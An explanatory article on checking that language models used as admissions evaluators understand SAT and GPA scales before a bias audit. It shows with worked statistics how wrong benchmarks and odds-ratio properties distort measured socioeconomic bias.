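# Checking That Language Models Know Real-World Benchmarks Before Using Them as Evaluators

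## Language models as evaluators and the benchmarks they need

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large collections of text, that produces text in reply to a written request called a prompt. Most people know these programs as chatbots, but researchers have also tried them as judges in hiring, health care and essay scoring. An *evaluator model* is a language model that is asked to score, rank, admit or reject people or pieces of work. The prompt usually assigns the model a role, presents a profile and specifies the form of the answer. In a study of college admissions, *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) gave each model the role of a member of a college's admissions committee, showed it one applicant at a time and asked for a one-word answer, "admit" or "reject".

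A profile of this sort contains numbers that mean little by themselves. To interpret a test score of 1200 and an average grade of 3.6, a reader needs to know how high the scales go and what other applicants tend to have. The outside figures people use to interpret a score, such as its range, average or usual cutoff, are its *real-world benchmarks*. (AI researchers more often use "benchmark" to mean a set of test problems for comparing models.) Some researchers therefore begin with a *knowledge check*, in which they ask a model plain questions about the field before they let it judge anyone. They do this mainly because they want to measure prejudice, and a model that does not know the scale can produce results that are easy to mistake for prejudice.

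### How a bias audit works

A *bias audit* tests whether an evaluator's decisions change with a group cue when qualifications are equal. A *group cue* is a detail in a profile that signals membership of a group, such as a first name. Some cues signal *socioeconomic status* (SES), a person's standing by income, parental education and similar measures. For example, a profile may state that the applicant is first-generation (roughly, that neither parent finished college, though colleges define the term differently) or eligible for a fee waiver, which exempts low-income students from application fees.

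In the simplest design, a researcher writes a profile and makes a copy that changes only the cue, keeping grades, test scores and activities the same. The model decides on each version in a separate prompt, so it can't compare them. The researcher repeats this over hundreds or thousands of pairs, often varying the wording of the prompt and the order of the details because models can react to both. If the yes rates for the two versions differ by more than chance would allow, the cue is the only remaining explanation.

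Equal qualifications matter because real groups differ in theirs. In the College Board's *2025 SAT Suite of Assessments Annual Report* (2025), students who used a fee waiver to take the SAT, a US college admissions test, on a weekend averaged 1053 points, while weekend test takers who did not use one averaged 1189. An evaluator that considered only scores would admit a smaller share of the students with waivers. Matched pairs remove this difference by giving both applicants the same qualifications. Researchers can also generate many varied profiles and use a regression to estimate how much the cue shifts the decision among applicants of similar merit, as Nghiem and colleagues did. This method allows more realistic applicants, but it adjusts only for the measure of merit in the regression, so any finer difference in qualifications still affects the result.

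Auditors commonly use two numbers to report a cue's effect. Suppose a model admits 60 of 100 applicants with the cue and 50 of 100 without it. The *percentage-point gap* is the yes rate with the cue minus the yes rate without it, here 60 − 50 = +10 points. The *odds ratio* is the odds of a yes with the cue divided by the odds without it, where the odds are the number of yeses divided by the number of noes. Here the odds are 60/40 = 1.5 with the cue and 50/50 = 1 without it, so the odds ratio is 1.5/1 = 1.5. An odds ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference, and a value below 1 means it lowers the odds of a yes.

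An odds ratio of 1.5 here means that admission is only 1.2 times as likely with the cue (60 versus 50), though people often read it as "one and a half times as likely". The odds ratio and the gap in admit rates can also give very different impressions of the same model. If a strict evaluator admits 3 of 100 applicants with the cue and 2 of 100 without it, the odds ratio is (3/97)/(2/98), again about 1.5, but the gap falls from ten percentage points to one. Audits that use regression tend to report odds ratios because the usual regression for yes-or-no decisions gives them directly. A reader who wants to know how many applicants the cue affects needs the admit rates too.

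### The SAT and the grade point average

The SAT is a standardized test that American colleges use in choosing students. More than 8,000 candidates took the first SAT on June 23, 1926, and about two million students now take it each year (Lamb, 2026, *A century of the SAT*). The total score ranges from 400 to 1600 and is the sum of two section scores, one for reading and writing and one for mathematics, each from 200 to 800 (College Board, *What Do My SAT Suite Scores Mean?*).

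In 1995 the SAT's owners changed how they converted raw results into reported scores, which Lamb describes as a "recentering" on student averages, so the same total reflects different performance before and after that year. In 2005 they added an essay section and raised the maximum score from 1600 to 2400, according to the Texas Tribune (2014). The maximum returned to 1600 with the redesigned test, which students first took in March 2016, according to a College Board guide for colleges.

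For about eleven years, a total of 1400 meant something very different from what it means today. Percentile ranks, which give the share of a comparison group that a student equaled or beat, show the difference. The College Board gives current ranks in *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles* and ranks for the longer scale in *SAT Percentile Ranks for Males, Females and Total Group* (2011).

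| Comparison group | Percentile of a 1200 | Percentile of a 1400 |
|---|---|---|
| All US students in grades 11 and 12, current scale | 81 | 97 |
| Recent graduates who took the SAT, current scale | 75 | 93 |
| College-bound seniors of 2011, 2400-point scale | 17 | 39 |

(The 2011 ranks count only students who scored lower, whereas the current ones include ties, which makes a difference of about one point for these totals.) The average in 2011 was 1,501, nearly the top of the present scale. If a language model's training text spans both periods, it contains descriptions of 1400 as an excellent score and as a below-average one, often without a date.

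The *grade point average* (GPA) summarizes a student's high school grades in one number. On the unweighted scale, an A counts 4 points, a B counts 3 and so on down, so the maximum is 4.0. Many high schools also compute a weighted GPA that gives extra points for harder courses. If an A in an advanced course counts 5, averages can exceed 4.0, and a 4.0 might come from straight A's in ordinary courses or straight B's in advanced ones.

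Researchers use different scales for high school grades. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well test scores and grades predict success at highly selective colleges, puts every student on the unweighted 4.0 scale, using the admissions offices' own conversions where a high school graded differently. Nghiem and colleagues started with weighted averages that the Common App, a shared application platform, reports between 0 and 1, and rescaled them to run from 1 to 5. A 4.0 is therefore a perfect record in the data on selective colleges but one point below the maximum in the profiles that the models judged.

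### One score, several readings

Knowing the right scale isn't enough to judge how good a score is. A 1200 on the current SAT looks strong next to the average for the class of 2026, which the College Board's *As the SAT Turns 100, Nearly 2 Million Students* (2026) reported as 1045, up 16 points in a year. But its percentile depends on the comparison group. A 1200 is at the 81st percentile of all students in the last two years of high school and at the 75th among those who took the test. Friedman and colleagues call it the 75th percentile "of the national distribution of scores", which matches the rank among test takers.

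How good an SAT score is also depends on the school. A student with a 1200 is one of the better students in their year at a high school where the typical score is 950, but below average at a school that averages 1250. Even a whole state can average that high. North Dakota's test takers in the class of 2025 averaged 1254, according to The Admissions Abstract's *Choices and the SAT* (2025). But local averages depend heavily on who takes the test. Where few students choose to take the SAT, the average describes only those students and is a poor guide to the schools. Nationally, students who took it only on a school day, often because their state or district tests everyone, averaged 906 in the College Board data for 2025, while those who tested only on weekends averaged 1173.

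At the most selective colleges, the same 1200 is a low score. Friedman and colleagues studied students at several "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the eight Ivy League universities plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford) and called those with a 1200 "lower-scoring". These students earned a first-year college GPA 0.43 points lower than students of similar background with a perfect 1600, and were 42 percentage points more likely to receive at least one grade of C+ or below. An evaluator model that rejects a 1200 may therefore be interpreting the score correctly if it is screening for such a college, but probably not if the college has ordinary entrants.

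### Three kinds of knowledge about a scale

An evaluator can have three kinds of knowledge about a score, and having one does not guarantee the others. The simplest is knowing the scale's limits. The SAT total, for example, runs from 400 to 1600, and a model either gives both numbers correctly or does not.

Knowledge of what counts as good is harder to pin down, because it depends on a comparison group, and the limits are no substitute for it. The midpoint of the SAT scale, 1000, happens to fall close to the average score. The midpoint of an unweighted GPA scale, 2.0, is a C average and nowhere near what a typical applicant to a selective college presents. Among applicants to the colleges that Friedman and colleagues studied, a drop in GPA from 4.0 to 3.2 is as large, relative to the spread of applicants, as a drop from 1600 to 1200 on the SAT. The GPA drop covers a fifth of its scale and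 the SAT drop a third. A model that judged each number by its distance from the maximum would be too kind to the grades. Researchers probe this kind of knowledge with a *calibration question*, which takes a particular value and asks how good it is: "Is 3.0 a good GPA?" (The name has nothing to do with the calibration of probabilities, which concerns whether a model is right as often as its stated confidence implies.)

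Another kind of knowledge is how groups differ on the scale. In the College Board's 2025 SAT figures, students whose parents had no high school diploma averaged 874, while students with a parent who held a graduate degree averaged 1177. Averages also rose with the median income of the student's neighborhood, from 897 in the poorest fifth to 1161 in the richest. A model could state the minimum and maximum SAT scores correctly and rate a 1200 sensibly without knowing about these differences.

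People disagree about whether an evaluator should act on group averages. An SAT score of 1100 is 226 points above the average for students whose parents did not finish high school and 77 points below the average for the children of graduate-degree holders. Advocates of holistic review, in which colleges weigh grades and scores together with an applicant's circumstances, regard that context as part of the achievement. If the aim is only to predict college grades, the case for adjusting is weak. Friedman and colleagues found that Ivy-Plus students from different backgrounds who had the same test scores earned similar first-year grades, with those from less advantaged high schools doing slightly worse if anything. The disagreement matters for audits because a model that knows the group averages and adjusts for them will change its decisions when the cue changes, and the audit will record a difference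 whether or not the college would have wanted the adjustment.

### Why researchers ask first

Suppose a college wants to admit everyone with an SAT total of at least 1000. Ten applicants with fee waivers have 1100 each, and ten without waivers have 1250 each, so all twenty should get in. But the evaluator model treats the SAT as a test out of 2400 and sets its *cutoff*, the score above which it admits an applicant, at half the maximum, or 1200. It rejects all ten applicants with waivers and admits the other ten. The percentage-point gap between the two admit rates is −100, the worst possible, which would look like severe prejudice against poor students even though the waiver played no part in any decision. One sentence stating the correct range of the test might well fix the problem, whereas an instruction to disregard family income would not help any of the applicants.

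Matched pairs would expose this error, since the model would reject both copies of a profile with an 1100 and the gap would be zero. The knowledge check would still be useful, because a zero gap from a model that rejects every such applicant would reveal little about how it treats the cue when the decision could go either way. A misplaced cutoff can also turn an easy case into a close one, where a slight preference that would otherwise go unnoticed decides the outcome. The check takes few prompts compared with the audit itself. Nghiem and colleagues asked their models one question about the SAT and five about GPA before sending them some five million prompts.

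## The questions asked before an admissions audit

The SAT question was "What is the range of total SAT scores?" For GPA, Nghiem and colleagues asked "Is [x] a good high school GPA?" with x set to 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0. They expected the answers to "roughly map to" poor, poor, mediocre, good and good, and they report that all four models passed. How reassuring this is depends on what the models had to do next and which wrong ideas the six questions could have exposed.

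### The design of the study

Privacy rules make real applications hard to obtain, so Nghiem and colleagues wrote a program that generates applicants from published statistics. It draws a family income, then picks the other details to follow patterns that the College Board and the Common App have reported. For example, SAT scores correlate with income more strongly than grades do (the targets were about 0.4 and 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The program produced 30,000 profiles in three batches of 10,000. Each profile lists nine details: GPA, SAT total, the numbers of extracurricular activities, leadership roles and awards, first-generation status, fee-waiver eligibility, type of high school and ZIP code. The researchers wanted enough applicants with fee waivers to study, so about 41% of the synthetic applicants have them, compared with roughly 26% of real Common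 App applicants.

The 60 colleges came from three tiers of selectivity, with 20 in each. Colleges in the top tier accept fewer than 15% of applicants, those in the middle tier 15–30%, and those in the third tier 30–50%. In the federal data the study used, Yale's acceptance rate was 7%, Boston University's was 20%, and the University of Texas at Austin's was 32%. Each college received one of the three batches at random, so the synthetic applicants to Yale were about as strong as those to any other college on the list.

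The four evaluator models were Qwen2, Mistral v0.3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, all from 2024 with openly available weights. They are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers chose this size because they had limited computing power, and they warn that other models may behave differently. They also compressed the models to four bits per parameter and used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

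Each model judged 10,000 applicants for each of the 60 colleges under two conditions, for a total of 4.8 million decisions across all models. One prompt gave the college's name, its tier and the tier's range of acceptance rates, and the other gave the college's exact acceptance rate. The researchers then repeated a tenth of the first condition with a request for a short explanation, which added about 240,000 decisions. They used three wordings of the request and three orders for the details in a profile.

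Nghiem and colleagues combined the academic details into an index so they could compare applicants of similar merit. GPA and SAT each have a weight of 0.35, the number of activities 0.2, and leadership roles and awards 0.1 each. Grades and test scores make up nearly two-thirds of the total weight, so a model that misread either scale would often differ from the index in which applicants it rated as strong. This is a good reason to check those two scales first.

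### What the published account leaves out

Nghiem and colleagues describe the check in one paragraph of an appendix. They do not print the models' answers, say how many times they asked each question, or mention any alternative wordings. They also give no rule for converting an answer into a grade, which takes some judgment. A chatbot asked about a 3.0 might well reply that it is a solid average but not competitive at selective colleges, and one reader could grade that answer "mediocre" and another "good". The word "roughly" suggests that the researchers allowed some leeway.

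The researchers were more careful elsewhere in the study. When they had another language model label 60,000 of the explanations, two of them each labeled 200 samples by hand to check its labels. The knowledge check was a preliminary step rather than a finding, so its brief treatment is understandable, but readers can't verify the pass or tell whether it was clear or narrow.

### What a pass rules out

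A model that gives the SAT's score range as "400 to 1600" is using the current scale rather than the 2400-point scale of 2005 to 2016, at least when asked directly. This rules out the most damaging mistake, because a model with the wrong maximum would misjudge nearly every applicant.

However, a model that can name the end points may still not know what the scores in between mean. Suppose a model knew only the limits and judged each score by its position on the scale. It would put an 800, which is a third of the way from 400 to 1600, at about the 33rd percentile, a 1200 at about the 67th and a 1400 at about the 83rd. Among test takers, a 1200 is actually at the 75th percentile and a 1400 at the 93rd, while Nghiem and colleagues put an 800 at around the 12th. The model would rate weak applicants much too high and strong ones somewhat too low, yet still pass. Moreover, no synthetic applicant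 scored below 800, so the lower limit the models had to name was at least 400 points below any score they would judge.

The GPA questions are more demanding. If a model's answers never get worse as the GPA rises, they depend only on two cutoffs, one between "poor" and "mediocre" and one between "mediocre" and "good". Each cutoff can be in any of six places: below 1.0, in one of the four gaps between neighboring values, or above 5.0. The second cutoff can't be lower than the first, but both can be in the same place, in which case the model never answers "mediocre". That leaves 6 × 7 / 2 = 21 possible patterns, and only one matches the expected answers.

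If the researchers forgave one wrong grade, four more patterns would pass. The table shows all five.

| 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Where "good" begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poor | poor | mediocre | good | good | between 3.0 and 4.0 (expected pattern) |
| poor | mediocre | mediocre | good | good | between 3.0 and 4.0 |
| poor | poor | poor | good | good | between 3.0 and 4.0 |
| poor | poor | good | good | good | between 2.0 and 3.0 |
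| poor | poor | mediocre | mediocre | good | between 4.0 and 5.0 |

Even on the lenient reading, a pass rules out 16 of the 21 patterns, including rating every GPA as good and rating every GPA below 5.0 as no better than poor.

A model can give the expected answers to all five questions with its cutoff for a "good" GPA anywhere between 3.0 and 4.0, the range that includes most applicants. In the first batch of profiles, Nghiem and colleagues report a mean GPA of 3.60, a median of 3.67 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.56. If the grades followed a bell curve with that mean and spread, about 62% of applicants would fall between 3.0 and 4.0. A model with a cutoff of 3.1 would then classify 81% of all applicants as having good grades, while one with a cutoff of 3.9 would classify only 30% that way. Very few applicants have a GPA below 2.0, so the questions about 1.0 and 2.0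 mainly test whether the model treats higher GPAs as better.

The check also leaves out extracurricular details, although 99% of the model explanations that the researchers later labeled mentioned them. According to figures that Nghiem and colleagues cite, the average Common App applicant lists 6.86 activities, 0.95 of them with a leadership role. A model that expected several leadership roles would mark down almost every applicant, and questions about the SAT or GPA could not reveal this.

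### How many correct answers are enough

One correct answer is weak evidence that a model will keep answering correctly. If the model answers wrongly with probability p each time, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate, which is the highest rate that would still produce a perfect run one time in twenty. For runs of about 30 or more, the bound is close to 3/n.

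| Correct answers in a row | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The second row applies if each model answered each of the six questions once and the questions are equally hard. In that case, a model with a perfect score could still have an error rate of more than one in three.

The usual formula for an error bar hides this problem because it multiplies the share of correct answers by the share of wrong ones, so the error bar has zero width when a model gets everything right. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) criticizes this formula for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the paper's simulations, error bars meant to contain a model's true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The paper recommends the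 Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian alternative. If a model answers six out of six questions correctly, the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 61% to 100%.

It makes more sense to write 60 versions of each question, varying the phrasing and surrounding text as a real application would, than to ask the same question 60 times. The models in the admissions study used greedy decoding, so they would give the same answer to every identical prompt. Random sampling could vary the answers, but it would test the models under different conditions from the audit. With 60 versions, the resulting bound applies to questions of that kind. For six questions and four models, this takes 1,440 prompts, or 0.03% of the 4.8 million that the main audit used.

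### What a failure shows

A wrong answer is harder to interpret than a right one. If a model says that SAT totals run from 200 to 800, it may not know the test, or it may have overlooked the word "total" and given the range for one section. If it says 600 to 2400, which was correct until early 2016, it has learned a real scale but applied it to the wrong years. A researcher can tell these cases apart by asking for the range in a particular year, and can correct the outdated scale by stating the current one in the prompt.

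The question about a GPA of 5.0 is ambiguous because it doesn't specify a scale. The unweighted scale stops at 4.0, so a model that knows this scale might say a 5.0 is impossible and fail, because the expected answer is "good". Another model might pass just because 5 is more than 4. The first model's failure would still be useful to know about, because the synthetic GPAs go up to 5 and the profiles don't name a scale either. That model might treat one sample applicant's GPA of 4.17 as an error. Stating the scale in both the question and the profiles would fix the problem.

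A model may also decline to answer. If it says that a number can't capture a student's worth, its knowledge of the scale remains untested. Saying that the answer depends on the college is arguably better than any of the expected answers, because the meaning of a score varies so much with the comparison group. A scoring rule should therefore have separate categories for refusals and for answers that ask for missing information. Counting both as ignorance could lead a researcher to exclude a model for being cautious, when the solution would be to ask a more specific question.

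The yes-or-no form of the GPA questions may cause errors too. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models the same questions in different forms. For example, a neutral version asked whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void", and another asked whether it was valid, yes or no. In English, the yes-or-no form made all five models choose the negative answer more often. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the five, the share of negative answers rose from 14% to 41%. Four of the five also favored "no" when asked whether they *disagreed* that the clause was valid, even though "no" then meant that it was valid, so they seemed to favor the word itself. All the texts were legal ones, and Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish, so the size of the effect on questions about grades is unknown.

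In the GPA check, a model biased toward answering "no" would be right about 1.0 and 2.0 and wrong about 4.0 and 5.0. The models answered correctly for the two high values, so any such bias can't have been overwhelming. At 3.0, however, the bias would be undetectable, because "no, not really" fits the expected answer of "mediocre". A researcher could avoid the problem by asking whether a 3.0 is poor, mediocre or good and varying the order of the options between prompts.

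### A sharper set of questions

The easiest improvement is to ask about more GPAs in the range where most applicants fall. Adding 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8 would locate the cutoff for "good" to within 0.2 points. On the bell curve used above, a 0.2-point gap contains at most about 14% of applicants, compared with 62% for the gap between 3.0 and 4.0. The question should also name a purpose, such as admission to a particular college.

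Percentile questions would do the same for the SAT. "What percentage of SAT takers score 1200 or lower?" has a published answer of 75%, and a researcher can score a reply by its distance from that figure without interpreting words like "good". *What Are the Odds?* (Paruchuri, Garrison and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on estimating percentiles in idealized and real-world distributions. Models did better when the prompt included real-world context, example values or summary statistics. A simplified description of the distribution also helped, even when it was not quite right.

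Language models often do poorly on questions about distributions. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested this knowledge with ten sets of US data on subjects such as income, health and crime. A model scores 0 if it does no better than treating all answers as equally likely, and 100 if its answers match the data as closely as sampling error allows. On the simpler tasks, the best models averaged 22 when the researchers asked about a person ("Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?") and inferred percentages from how strongly the model favored each answer, and 41 when the question asked for the probability directly. On a set of harder tasks, a method that always gave the overall national rate, regardless of the person, scored 46. Plečko and colleagues note that the scores of all the models they tested would fall to nearly zero if measured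 against that method.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the data included SAT scores. A model might do better on SAT percentiles, since the College Board publishes them in a table that may be in its training text. The results are still a reason to test this knowledge separately, and the jump from 22 to 41 suggests asking for the percentage directly.

National percentiles do not show how an applicant compares with the others at a given college, so a researcher can ask the model for the college's middle range, the two SAT scores between which the middle half of its entering students fall. A model that gives the correct national percentile for a 1200 but puts Yale's middle range at 1100 to 1300 would admit far too many people there. The published ranges used to check the answers describe the students who enrolled, who tend to be stronger than the applicants. At colleges where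 scores are optional, the ranges cover only the enrolled students who submitted one. Some colleges in the third tier report little about their admissions, so the model's answers for them may be impossible to check. One top-tier college in the list that Nghiem and colleagues compiled said that it did not consider test scores at all, so its middle range is best ignored.

Asking for a college's acceptance rate tests whether the model has learned how selective the college is. The four models in this study all passed the same check, yet the share of applicants they admitted to top-tier colleges ranged from almost none to more than 40%, so this question would have been useful. The correct answers are in the federal data, and later experiments add the rate to the prompt to see what changes. But an acceptance rate specifies only what share of applicants to admit, not how qualified they must be. The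 University of Miami and the North Carolina branch of DeVry University, a career-oriented school, both had a rate of 33%, so a model given only that figure would have no reason to expect different students at the two.

The rate and the middle range can lead to different decisions. The synthetic applicants had a mean SAT score of about 1200 and a standard deviation of about 200. A model that admitted the top 7% of them to Yale on test scores alone would set its cutoff near 1500. Yale's real applicants are presumably much stronger than this batch, so an evaluator that applied Yale's standard would accept fewer than 7% of the batch. A low admit rate is easier to interpret if the researcher knows that the model has both figures right, since the model may be applying the college's standard rather than matching its admission rate.

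Scale conversion questions would test whether a model can identify which scale a number belongs to. One such question is "A student scored 1400 on the SAT in 2011. Was that above average?" The answer is no, because the test was then scored out of 2400 and the average was about 1,500. A model that had memorized only the current range would probably get it wrong. For grades, a researcher could ask what a weighted 4.0 would be on the unweighted scale. Nobody can answer that without the student's transcript, because the conversion depends on how many of the courses were advanced. A response that requests the transcript would therefore show a better understanding of the scale than one that gives a number.

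## How a wrong benchmark changes a measured bias

A short formula shows how an evaluator's mistake about a scale carries through to the figures that an audit reports. Let the cue equal 1 if a profile contains it and 0 if it doesn't. Then

log-odds of a yes = b × merit + g × cue − cutoff

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Zero means an even chance, a positive number means yes is more likely than no, and a negative number means the reverse. The slope b is the weight the evaluator gives each unit of merit, and g is the weight it gives the cue when merit is equal. The odds ratio is e (about 2.718) raised to the power g, so g = 0.7 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2. A bias audit is meant to measure g, while a knowledge check concerns b and the cutoff.

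For a hypothetical evaluator, let merit be the SAT total, with invented values of b = 0.01, a cutoff of 12 and g = 0.7. An applicant with a 1200 and no cue has an even chance, because 0.01 × 1200 − 12 = 0.

The probability here is how often the model answers yes to profiles that have the same merit and cue but differ in details the formula leaves out, such as the number of awards. The models in the admissions study gave the same answer to the same prompt every time, so the probability doesn't come from randomness in their answers.

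### A misplaced cutoff

An evaluator that uses the wrong benchmark for merit places applicants too close to the borderline or too far from it. The table varies only the cutoff for an applicant with a score of 1200. The last column shows roughly how many profiles an auditor needs in each version, with and without the cue, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level.

| SAT total with an even chance | Log-odds without the cue | Yes rate without the cue | Yes rate with the cue | Gap in points | Profiles needed |
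|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | −5 | 0.67% | 1.34% | +0.7 | 3,500 |
| 1200 | 0 | 50.0% | 66.8% | +16.8 | 130 |
| 900 | +3 | 95.3% | 97.6% | +2.3 | 1,000 |

The preference and the odds ratio are the same in every row, but the gap ranges from 0.7 to 16.8 points. Both copies of a matched profile face the same cutoff, but subtracting one yes rate from the other does not cancel the cutoff's effect, because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. An auditor testing a few hundred pairs would probably find no bias in the first row's evaluator. If someone then corrected its cutoff to 1200, a gap of 16.8 points would appear, and the correction would seem to have made the model prejudiced.

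In theory, a misplaced cutoff doesn't change the odds ratio, but an auditor has to estimate that ratio from yes and no decisions, and one of the two may be scarce. Nghiem and colleagues left Llama out of their odds ratios for the one-word decisions because it rejected nearly everyone. Hiring audits can have the opposite problem. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of whether résumés still reveal a person's ethnic background after identifying fields are removed, most models shortlisted every candidate, so their decisions could not show any disparity.

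Asking for a score instead of a yes or no recovers some of the lost information. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring evaluators, found differences between the effects of a job's required qualifications in 39 of 56 combinations of job and evaluator when the evaluators gave scores, but in only 15 when they made yes-or-no decisions. However, a difference in scores matters to an applicant only if it changes the decision. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), an audit of models that handle complaints, found that an improvement in scores does not always improve the outcome.

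*Same Facts, Different Remedy* also recommends positive controls, changes that should alter the decision. An admissions auditor could raise an applicant's SAT score from 1000 to 1400 and check whether the decision changes. If it never does, finding no gap for the fee waiver is weak evidence of fairness.

### A flattened scale

A model may know that higher scores are better without knowing how much better they are. Suppose the example evaluator gives each SAT point half its proper weight, so b falls from 0.01 to 0.005. If the cutoff term is also halved, from 12 to 6, a score of 1200 still gives an even chance.

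Dividing g by b gives the number of extra SAT points that would have the same effect as the cue. When b is halved, this number doubles from 0.7/0.01 = 70 to 0.7/0.005 = 140, although g is unchanged. An auditor who reports the odds ratio would see no difference between the two evaluators, even though an applicant without the cue would need 140 extra points rather than 70 to make up for lacking it.

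The gap grows too, because a flatter scale leaves more applicants near the borderline. If the applicants' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 1200 and a standard deviation of 200, the average gap rises from 10.5 to 14.1 points. A calibration question would probably not expose the error. The flattened evaluator still ranks every score correctly and has its borderline in the right place, so it could label 1000 as weak and 1400 as strong.

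### The wrong version of the test

An evaluator that mistakes the current SAT for the 2400-point version makes both errors at once. A 1400 is 83% of the way up a scale from 400 to 1600 but only 44% of the way up one from 600 to 2400. If the evaluator judges by position on the scale, it treats a 1400 like a 933 on the current test. Each point also counts for a third less, because the longer scale spans 1,800 points instead of 1,200, so the cue becomes equivalent to 105 points instead of 70.

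| SAT total | Yes rate without the cue, right scale | Gap, right scale | Yes rate without the cue, wrong scale | Gap, wrong scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 12% | +9.5 | 0.5% | +0.5 |
| 1200 | 50% | +16.8 | 1.8% | +1.8 |
| 1400 | 88% | +5.6 | 6.5% | +5.8 |
| 1600 | 98% | +0.9 | 21% | +13.8 |

For applicants with a 1400, the gap barely changes while the yes rate falls from 88% to 6.5%. An auditor who tested only these applicants and published only the gap would see no sign of a problem. The gap grows about fifteenfold among applicants with a perfect score and nearly disappears among those with a 1200. A researcher could therefore report a strong bias or almost none, depending on the fictitious applicants' scores.

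### Too much weight on one measure

The errors so far distort an existing preference, but a model that misjudges the relative importance of grades and test scores can appear to have one even when g is zero. SAT scores in the synthetic profiles follow family income more closely than grades do, so poorer applicants trail by more on the SAT than on GPA. If an auditor compares applicants of equal overall merit, the poorer ones will tend to have lower SAT scores and higher grades than the richer ones. A model that overrates grades will then favor the poorer applicants, even if it ignores their background.

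Whether this could explain the results of the admissions study depends on its size. Nghiem and colleagues report odds ratios from 1.59 to 10.30 for fee waivers and first-generation status in the one-word decisions, with applicants sorted into fifths by the merit index. A rough calculation shows what the wrong weights could contribute:

1. If fee waivers went to exactly the poorest 41% of applicants, and income followed a bell curve, the two groups would differ in average income by about 1.6 standard deviations.
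2. Multiplying by the target correlations with income, 0.4 for the SAT and 0.15 for GPA, gives a difference of 0.64 standard deviations on the SAT, or about 130 points, and 0.24 on GPA. (The College Board's real figures for weekend test takers with and without waivers differ by 136 points.)
3. The SAT difference is larger by 0.4. Among applicants with the same sum of the two measures, this splits evenly, so those with waivers have SAT scores about 0.2 standard deviations lower and GPAs about 0.2 higher.
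4. Let the model ignore the SAT altogether, and let each standard deviation of GPA add 2 to the log-odds. The applicants with waivers gain 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is an odds ratio of about 1.5.

Even this extreme case only approaches the smallest reported value. An odds ratio of 5 would require each standard deviation of GPA to add about 8 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by nearly 3,000. In the study, moving up a fifth of the merit index multiplied the odds by less than 3. The wrong weights could produce a modest apparent preference, but they do not plausibly explain a large one.

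The income level of an applicant's ZIP code provides another test. Of the four socioeconomic details in the profiles, it had the strongest correlation with family income, so any bias that worked only through merit should appear there too. Yet applicants from richer ZIP codes had slightly better odds, by 3–8% for each fifth of the income range. This is some evidence against a hidden advantage for poorer applicants, although the regression includes all four details together, so the other three absorb part of the effect of income.

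The merit index may itself have a weighting problem. Nghiem and colleagues combined percentile ranks for SAT and GPA with standardized counts of activities, leadership roles and awards. If the ranks run from 0 to 1, their standard deviation is about 0.29, compared with 1 for the counts. SAT and GPA would account for only about a quarter of the variation in the index, despite having nearly two-thirds of the nominal weight. Within the same fifth of the index, richer applicants would tend to have higher SAT scores, so a model that relied mainly on scores and grades would favor them. This might explain the small advantage of richer ZIP codes, and it would make the preference for poorer applicants harder to dismiss.

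The data and code are public, so a researcher could settle this by entering SAT and GPA into the regression separately instead of using the index. Using matched pairs would also rule out this mechanism.

### Why odds ratios are hard to compare

An odds ratio of 5 for one model and 2 for another does not necessarily mean that the first has the stronger preference. *Logistic Regression* (Mood, 2010) explains that the usual regression for yes-or-no decisions cannot measure how much of the variation in those decisions it leaves unexplained. Instead, it assumes that the unexplained part has a fixed variance of 3.29 and rescales the coefficients to fit. If a model's decisions depend heavily on details outside the regression, all the coefficients shrink toward zero and the odds ratios shrink toward 1, even if those details are unrelated to the cue.

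Mood demonstrates the effect with artificial data on whether students go to university. Intelligence and sex both affect the outcome but are unrelated to each other. The odds ratio for a one-unit rise in intelligence is 2.24 when the regression leaves out sex and 2.69 when it includes sex. Statisticians call a measure that changes in this way noncollapsible. According to *Making apples from oranges*, a paper on medical trials, adding a characteristic that predicts the outcome to the regression changes the odds ratio even in an ideal randomized trial of any size. *Log Odds and Ends* states that "there is no one odds ratio", because each depends on the data and on the other variables in the regression.

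The original and flattened illustrative evaluators both have a true odds ratio of 2.01 at any given SAT score. An auditor who left SAT scores out of the regression would measure an odds ratio of 1.53 for the original evaluator and 1.79 for the flattened one. The flattened evaluator would look more biased only because SAT scores have less influence on its decisions.

The problem affects Nghiem and colleagues' comparison of one-word decisions with decisions that include an explanation. They conclude that explanations generally weaken the effect of the socioeconomic details, because the odds ratios mostly fall. For Mistral, the odds ratio for first-generation status fell from 5.75 to 3.54, but the odds ratio for moving up one merit quintile also fell, from 2.94 to 1.58.

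A change in unexplained variation scales the coefficients for first-generation status and merit by the same factor, so it does not affect their ratio. Without explanations, the effect of first-generation status equaled a move of ln 5.75 / ln 2.94 = 1.6 steps up the merit index. With explanations, it equaled ln 3.54 / ln 1.58 = 2.8 steps. Mistral's preference for first-generation status grew relative to merit even though its odds ratio fell, which is the pattern of a flattened scale.

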